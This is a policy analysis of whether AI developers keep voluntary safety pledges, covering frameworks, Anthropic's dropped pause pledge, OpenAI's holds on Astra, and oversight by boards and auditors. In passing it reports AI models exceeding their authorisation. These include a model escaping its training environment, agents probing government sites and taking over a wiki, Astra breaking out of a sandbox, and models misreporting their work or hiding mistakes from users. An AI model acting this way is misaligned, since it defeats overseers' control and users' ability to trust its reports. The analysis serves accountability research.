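The figure for model weights comes from the abstract, which puts 11 companies at zero. A detailed table in the same paper gives 23% and puts ten at zero, because it counts Palantir as meeting all three indicators. The difference looks large because the score rests on only 48 yes/no answers, of which either eight or 11 were yes. Either way, most companies published nothing that counted toward the score. They have a good reason to be discreet, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

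The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The gap may partly reflect reporting capacity, since the six include some of the world's richest companies, which have plenty of staff to write reports.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its disclosures suggest. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their commitments, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The scorers also gave credit for the minimum that could count. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

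A yes/no indicator also can't distinguish good testing from hurried testing. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who find bugs excluded problems with its models. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have widened the scheme by then, or the scorers may have applied a looser standard than Transformer. Transformer's writer discloses that their partner works at Google DeepMind, though the article also criticises Google.

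The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because it did not score the companies before they signed. All 16 companies publicly describe what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants customers would do this without a promise. The evidence is almost two years old, so it covers none of the models or incidents of 2025 and 2026.

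The White House commitments include no promise to delay or withhold a model, so none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company did so. A company could meet all 30 and still release a model that had failed the company's own tests.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

In mid-March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Excluding these nine, 11 of the 20 signatories had a framework, though xAI's was still a draft.

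Nvidia had published a framework by December 2025, when METR still listed the other six companies as having none. So 60% of the signatories eventually kept the promise to publish. Nobody penalised the companies that did not. In July 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

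A company could keep the promise to publish a framework by publishing a vague document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm wording scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency.

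Scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected in a new industry, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best provision already in use for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest, having helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each score, so readers can check the reasoning. The study takes every promise at face value, so a company that promises a lot and does little would score well. It also scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

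The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose their own weights, and only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The table shows these grades beside SaferAI's scores for the five companies that appear in both.

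| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Future of Life Institute's grade for the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

SaferAI and the panel rank the companies in almost the same order, which gives the ranking some credibility. Their marks are harder to compare, because SaferAI gives percentages of an ideal drawn from industries such as nuclear power, while the panel gives letter grades. In the institute's overall grades, which cover much more than frameworks, Anthropic got a C+ and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

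Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so some of the marks reward cooperation with campaigners. Panel members' individual grades are confidential. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

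The panel reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came near specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is the panel's most important finding, and it is easier to check than the grades.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, implied that it would pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before stricter safeguards were ready. In May 2025 it applied the first set of these safeguards, known as ASL-3, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards include filters that block help with making chemical and biological weapons.

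Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved its stronger safeguards against theft of model weights by hostile states into the second category. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund (Centre for the Governance of AI), Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

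Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to problems with its old policy. The policy's thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that it could not persuade them with evidence it was unsure about itself, in a political climate that favoured competitiveness.

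The company also said that it might not be able to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

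Williams and Freund report two further reasons. A developer that pauses alone may let less careful developers take the lead and may lose its ability to do safety research. If crossing a threshold triggers a long pause, the company also has an incentive not to admit crossing it.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and will grade its own progress towards them, but it says the goals are not "hard commitments".

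The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse this one. Williams and Freund argue that the pledge to pause mattered because a company that broke it by releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have faced a scandal, and perhaps regulators. Releasing a model with a report that calls the risk too high will draw less attention. Other developers copied Anthropic's first policy, and they may now weaken theirs too, without publishing such reports.

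Some people also felt misled. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. At first this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the policy's second version, in October 2024, widened it to cover any competitor on course to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Many readers had thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

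Even so, they came around to the change after disliking it at first. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used its footnote and argued that the extra risk was small. They think admitting the problem openly was better than either. They would still have liked firmer promises that put little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a board vote before deploying a very capable model.

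Anthropic's point about incentives is a good one, but the company could have addressed it without giving up the pause, by letting an outside evaluator decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The point about rivals is harder to answer, because a pause that lasted until Anthropic reached a level of security that nobody can yet build might have lasted years. A pause of limited length would have set the company back less. Nine months later Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks with no pledge requiring it, so it seems the company could have kept a promise to pause for about that long.

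### Frameworks as drafts for law

These policies look better when judged as drafts for legislation. Anthropic hoped from the start that its policy would inform law, and it counts this among the policy's successes. California, New York and the EU now require or expect frontier developers to publish similar frameworks. Companies can find out which safeguards are practical and correct a bad rule within weeks, while a legislature may need years. Lawmakers can then require the practical safeguards.

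So far, however, lawmakers have required companies to publish frameworks but not to commit to pausing. California can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but it can't use that power to enforce a pause the framework doesn't promise.

Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents, reproduces the framework's list of changes. Anthropic revised the framework's risk thresholds in March, June and July 2026, in one case to "better reflect the underlying threat model". That wording does not show whether a threshold became stricter or looser. The researchers could not find the three earlier versions on the website hosting the framework, so they could not compare the versions.

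Anthropic has also changed its Responsible Scaling Policy quickly. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the change list in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In mid-November, METR's *Published company policies* still listed the July version as the latest.

Frequent changes are reasonable if these policies are drafts, but they make it hard for employees, customers and others to rely on what a policy says today. SaferAI's researchers suggest publishing each change with the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell whether a company is improving its policy or backing away from it. Companies should also keep the old versions online.

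### Promises to publish and promises to hold back

The table puts promises of different kinds side by side. The White House rows count companies with public evidence by the end of 2024.

| Kind of promise | What the company promised | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Describe what its models can do (White House) | 16 of 16 |
| Publish | Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
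| Publish | Report the results of safety evaluations (White House) | 5 of 16 |
| Invest | Advance AI safety research (White House) | 12 of 16 |
| Test | Test its models internally for dangers (White House) | 7 of 16 |
| Test | Cover all the dangers listed in the commitment (White House) | 2 of 16 |
| Share | Give governments information that is not public (White House) | 2 of 16 |
| Hold back | Pause if models near danger levels (companies' own frameworks) | Four leading developers weakened or dropped it |

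As far as outsiders can see, companies keep promises to publish or invest more often than promises to test. They are also more willing to publish information that helps sell a product than information that might embarrass them, since all 16 described their models' abilities but only five reported safety evaluations. The investment score is less impressive than it looks because "advancing AI safety research" is so vague that a company could satisfy it with a modest project.

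Nobody can calculate how often companies keep promises to hold back. The White House signatories made no such promise. The Seoul signatories did, and 12 of the 20 published a framework, but SaferAI found that most of these frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, which leaves the decision to the company. An outsider can hardly prove that a company broke such a promise. A company also doesn't break a pledge by rewriting it before a model reaches the threshold, though anyone who was counting on the pledge is no better off than if the company had broken it.

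The difference in cost probably explains much of this. Writing a framework takes some staff a few months, whereas holding back a model deprives a developer of income when the model is most valuable. Companies do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, after the institute had collected its evidence. But a written pledge is a poor predictor of whether they will.

xAI's record shows how little a threshold may count for when a product is ready. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and did not publish the evaluation results it had promised to share. The final version of the framework appeared in August without the thresholds.

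## Did a commitment change the decision? A test applied to real cases

A commitment changed a decision only if the company would have gone ahead without it. Companies that have promised caution sometimes hold a model back, but they also hold back models that perform badly or cost too much to run, and an embarrassing incident may stop work regardless of any promise. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the commitment, so outsiders have to infer it from the circumstances.

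### Five questions about a delay

1. Did the rule exist before the decision? If a company writes a rule on the day it announces a delay, the rule cannot have caused the delay.
2. Had the rule's trigger occurred? A rule about models that can hack well-defended systems does not explain a delay to a model that can't.
3. Did the company give up something measurable, such as weeks, sales or computing power? Postponing a product that was not ready costs very little.
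4. Do outsiders confirm the safety reason? They need to have seen the test results or the incident. A newspaper that repeats an announcement confirms only that the company made it.
5. Could weak performance, a shortage of computing power, an incident, official pressure or a wish for publicity explain the delay instead?

Holding back a model is weaker evidence that a company honours its pledge when the company had other reasons to do so. Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to honour its pledge as to ignore it. A company that honours the pledge will hold back a model that crosses the threshold eight times in ten. One that ignores it will do so only for some other reason, perhaps five times in ten just after a hacking scandal and one time in ten in a quiet month. If the company holds a model back in a quiet month, the observer should become 89% sure that it honours its pledge (0.8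 / 0.9). Just after a scandal, she should become only 62% sure (0.8 / 1.3). These figures are invented, but OpenAI made all its holds in the table within three months of the Hugging Face incident.

| Decision | Rule beforehand? | Trigger? | Measurable cost? | Outside confirmation? | Other explanations | Did a commitment change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, 7 August 2026 | Yes, from December 2023 | Probably | Paused jobs, number unknown | Partial | July incident; officials | Probably (moderate confidence) |
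| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced 18 August | None that clearly required it | Unclear | Two weeks | Of the incident | July incident | Probably not (moderate) |
| OpenAI's September pause | None for a general pause | An escape, but no published threshold | 11 days | Little | The escape; lawmakers | No (fairly high) |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A standard, with no published pass mark | The company says so | About 2½ to 7 weeks | No | Faults that customers would also dislike | Possibly (low) |
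| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No, it had dropped its pledge | No | At least six weeks | Of the delay, not the reason | Publicity; hardware; performance | No (high) |
| Anthropic does not release Claude 3.5 Opus, 2024 | Yes | No sign of it | A promised product | No safety reason to confirm | Weak results or running costs | No (high) |

### OpenAI's August hold

Press reports tend to merge two decisions OpenAI made that summer. Of the two, the decision to restrict work on Astra more plausibly resulted from a commitment. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates its Preparedness Framework to December 2023, more than two and a half years earlier. The framework counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the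 goal. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced the restrictions the next day.

Later tests support the conclusion. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

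The restrictions also fit the threshold better than they fit the July attack on Hugging Face. Astra played no part in that attack, so the attack alone does not explain why OpenAI singled out Astra. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests in which its stronger models used tools. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

The threshold may not have triggered the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 18 August OpenAI named both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, but two weeks later it described the pause as a response to the incident, as Fortune had done. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the pause began in July. If that is right, it began before anyone at OpenAI had concluded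 that Astra might be Critical, so the threshold cannot have triggered it. It is harder to tell whether the threshold caused the longer hold on the largest training run, because that hold concerned future versions of Astra and ended only when new security requirements were in place.

Official pressure is a serious alternative explanation for both decisions. US lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, and in June the government had chosen which customers could have OpenAI's previous model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. This suggests nobody ordered the delay, though a company that expects an order has good reason to act before it comes.

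The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These attacks tamper with software that their targets rely on. The finding supports the safety concern that led to the hold, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra kept within its limits much better than its predecessor.

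### The September pause

An incident is enough to explain this pause. OpenAI announced it five days after a model in training had reached a public chatbot on the internet, and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Securities and Exchange Commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases. Neither agency could verify the model's escape, which happened inside OpenAI's own systems.

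OpenAI had not published a rule requiring it to stop all training of its most capable models after an escape of this kind. But its August procedure for the most serious alerts gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. According to Mint, the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Unless OpenAI classed the alarm as less serious, its staff took about five times as long as the procedure allowed.

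*ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company said in a 30 November essay that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause lasted eleven days and seems to have been a genuine safety decision that no earlier promise required.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed this decision only after the Wall Street Journal had broken the story earlier the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The cancellation also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would normally want something to launch. Both facts count against publicity as the motive, although OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, spoke to the Journal.

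Jain said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users accurately what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. So OpenAI had some standard that the model missed, but nobody outside the company knows whether it set a pass mark before seeing the results or decided afterwards that they were not good enough.

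Rai (2026) reports in Mint's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain also described a trade-off between making the model persist with hard tasks and keeping it from doing things that nobody had authorised. The model had improved in some respects, so weak performance in the usual sense is an unlikely explanation for shelving it. But a model that misreports its own work is also a poor product. An accountant who asks it to reconcile 300 invoices needs to know whether it reconciled all of them, so OpenAI might have held the model back even without a safety policy.

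Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the scrapped version would have launched.

### Anthropic's November delay

This is the table's clearest case of a commitment not changing the decision, because Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause and no rule required it to delay. The higher standards Mathur describes may have caused the delay, but no earlier promise required Anthropic to raise them.

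The safety motive is plausible but harder to test. METR's researchers were inside the company until the end of October, but they measured how fast its models were improving and did not examine why it had postponed pretraining. Future evaluators may also struggle to test motives. thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

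Publicity is part of the measures' stated purpose. Amodei presents them as a "demonstration of our belief" in the legislation he proposes. He also says recruits have joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals copy those practices when they hear this. A visible delay can therefore help the company and still be sincere. Investors may have pushed for less delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shortness of the accompanying 14-day rule to their wish for quick releases.

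Some of the safety effort predates the essay. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026). If the company was also waiting for its new isolated computers, the delay had both a security reason and a hardware reason.

January will be a cleaner test because Anthropic has promised in advance to extend the delay if necessary, although Amodei hasn't said what would satisfy him.

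### A delay without a safety reason

In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, later that year. The date then disappeared from its website, and in November Amodei said only that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The article linked the delay to disappointing results across the leading companies.

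Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives a competing account from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In that version, the model trained well, and Anthropic used it privately to produce training data and judge answers for its smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens (fragments of words) for output from its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet's. If Sonnet could gain most of the larger model's capabilities this way, few customers would pay five times as much for the larger one.

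Anthropic already had a safety framework in 2024, but neither account mentions it. The case is a useful comparison because it looks just like a safety hold from outside. The company announced a model, kept it back and perhaps used it internally. If Anthropic had cited its framework as the reason for holding the model back, nobody outside the company could have disproved it.

### What pledges did in the chemical industry

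Other industries have made promises that researchers could check against years of data. In 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main trade association of US chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with their neighbours, but the programme had no explicit penalty for breaking them.

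Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of plants of similar size in the same line of business, using the reports required by federal law and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Between 1987 and 1996, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it reduced its emissions.

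Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable non-member plants. But in a companion study, the researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the correction for self-selection relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

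In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies for a more specific promise, which was to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 firms joined this 33/50 programme, and industry met the final target a year early. But the reduction included cuts made before the programme existed, and the Clean Air Act was already forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.

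Economists have disagreed about how much of the fall the pledge caused. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied 123 chemical firms from 1991 to 1993 and found that participation significantly reduced releases and, at first, lowered the return on investment, which is the kind of measurable sacrifice the third question is about. Martina Vidovic and Khanna (2007), with data to 1995, attributed the fall to a trend already under way. These economists had yearly figures that the law required many firms to report. For frontier AI, there are only a handful of decisions to study, and the evidence is mostly the companies' own descriptions of them.

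### The moratorium that held

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace it with graded safety precautions. No breach of the pause has come to light. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

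The letter described the experiments precisely enough for biologists to know whether theirs were covered. The pause was short, and a meeting was due to decide what came next. Few laboratories could do the work, their staff knew one another, and anyone who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had broken the pause. There was also no product to sell yet. The pause may have delayed little research, since some laboratories could not have done the experiments in those seven months anyway.

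In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard group to isolate the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

Some of these conditions exist in AI. OpenAI's Critical threshold was fairly specific, and its holds lasted weeks rather than years. But rivals sell similar products and cannot see what happens in one another's laboratories. OpenAI complained in its November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. The Washington Post noted that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

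The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that companies are more likely to keep promises when breaking them hurts the companies themselves. If so, a promise to stop AI agents from attacking other firms is more believable than a promise to give up a lead. An attack gets the company investigated, while much of the benefit of waiting goes to other people.

### Holds that nobody sees

The known cases leave out some of the framework's successes. If staff know that a model will fail a safety test, they may retrain it before anyone has announced it, and no delay appears. Outsiders learned of one internal pause because OpenAI described it afterwards in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. Companies can also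 publicise only the holds that make them look careful, so the record may be biased in either direction.

Companies also decide for themselves whether to sign, which makes a pledge's effect harder to measure. Suppose signatories held back 35% of models with serious faults before they signed and 40% afterwards, while other companies held back 10% throughout. The pledge raised the signatories' rate by five percentage points, but comparing the two groups after the signing would suggest it raised the rate by 30.

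The opposite can happen when companies sign to improve a bad reputation. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that Responsible Care had attracted a disproportionate share of heavy polluters, while a programme that expelled members for falling short had attracted cleaner firms. Almost every leading AI developer has signed something, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. The study that scored the White House commitments also had no scores from before the companies signed.

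### Records that would settle it

Most of the doubt in the table comes from missing documents that the companies probably have. An outside evaluator would need five records for each model:

- the planned release or training date, with every change to it;
- the test results, with the time at which staff received them;
- the version of the rule in force that day;
- the decision itself, with reasons that the people responsible wrote down at the time;
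- the use of the computers reserved for any postponed training run.

The computer records would show whether the chips had arrived, sat idle or been used for other work, which would largely settle whether a shortage of computing power explains a delay. The version of the rule matters because a company may have more than one. For example, thezvi objects that Anthropic wrote one document for California's law and kept another for its real decisions.

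The log has to cover every model that reaches testing, including those the company never announces. An evaluator could then compare models that narrowly crossed a threshold with those that narrowly missed it. If the rule drives decisions, delays should be much more common just above the threshold than just below it. If they are equally common on both sides, the company is probably reacting to something else, such as the news or its rivals. One developer tests too few models in a year for this comparison, so evaluators would have to pool several companies' records over several years, with roughly equivalent thresholds.

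## How to turn a promise into an obligation

A company's promise becomes an obligation when an outsider can detect a breach and make the company stop or pay. Most AI developers' promises lack at least one of these conditions. Companies and lawmakers can add what is missing in steps, from clearer wording, which takes almost no effort, to a statute that the company cannot rewrite.

### Wording and public reports

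The easiest improvement is to make a promise specific enough that others can tell when the company breaks it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model that reaches High capability is released. OpenAI judges what is sufficient, so nobody else can show that it released a model too early. Its August 2026 procedure for serious alerts, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), is much easier to check. It gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so outsiders could notice that staff took far longer to stop a training run in September.

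Regular public reports make it harder to hide a broken promise. In mid-September OpenAI said it would publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six of them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. In some cases models had hidden mistakes from users. OpenAI had admitted several earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. It also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, but did not disclose this because it did not consider it a security incident.

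OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account and did not show how often models misbehave, so readers cannot tell whether the problem is growing. Under a stronger promise, OpenAI would publish on set dates, report the number of incidents above a stated severity, and let an outside auditor check that number against its logs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

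- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

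The accord goes further than the 2023 White House commitments by making a board committee responsible for following up on the checkers' findings. But each company picks its own checker, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four layers sets a deadline, requires publication or specifies a result that would stop a release, so a company could wait until 2028 to hire its auditor and still comply.

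Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force because Congress did not pass it, no agency has the job of finding breaches, and it sets no penalty. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

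On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Checking four layers at each of six companies means 24 checks, and nobody appears to have published a tally.

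### Who can overrule or remove a chief executive

A board committee has force only if the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic gave part of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that at first let it elect one of five directors, then two, then three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

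The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board, but according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus describes no power for the trust to dismiss Amodei directly. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would.

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, outside investors gained little control. One share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and public shareholders have the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote Amodei. Public shareholders cannot vote the directors out, whether they object to a delayed model or want more caution.

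thezvi concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

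Anthropic's listing made it easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the company's stated mission and the people it affects. Before the listing, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares could sue over that balance. Now $2m worth is enough, or about 18,800 shares at the closing price on 30 November. Such a suit would rarely succeed, because the law accepts almost any rational decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest.

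The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI's company, appoints its directors and can remove them. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own thresholds. On paper this is stronger than the trust's power, because the committee can stop one model without replacing anyone. It is less clear how often the committee reviews the company's decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development, where the company's decisions "may be" overseen by the committee.

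OpenAI's history suggests that a legal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail in practice. The nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A board is more likely to use a power to delay one release by a month, since few employees would resign over that.

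### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor mostly judges the material a company provides. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it promised some outside review of its risk reports, and in May METR (2026) published its assessment of a section of the February report. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions. Anthropic did not have to change its plans as a result.

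An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for things the company has not offered to show. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun doing this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The table sets out the differences.

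| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Examiners in large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | One researcher each for three weeks, accompanied on site and using OpenAI's devices | Legal right to see the bank's records |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors, for its share | Banks, through fees to the regulator |
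| Who may publish | METR, without approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object in public | The evaluators, but only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and they could not disclose the redactions | Hardly anyone; findings on single banks are mostly confidential |
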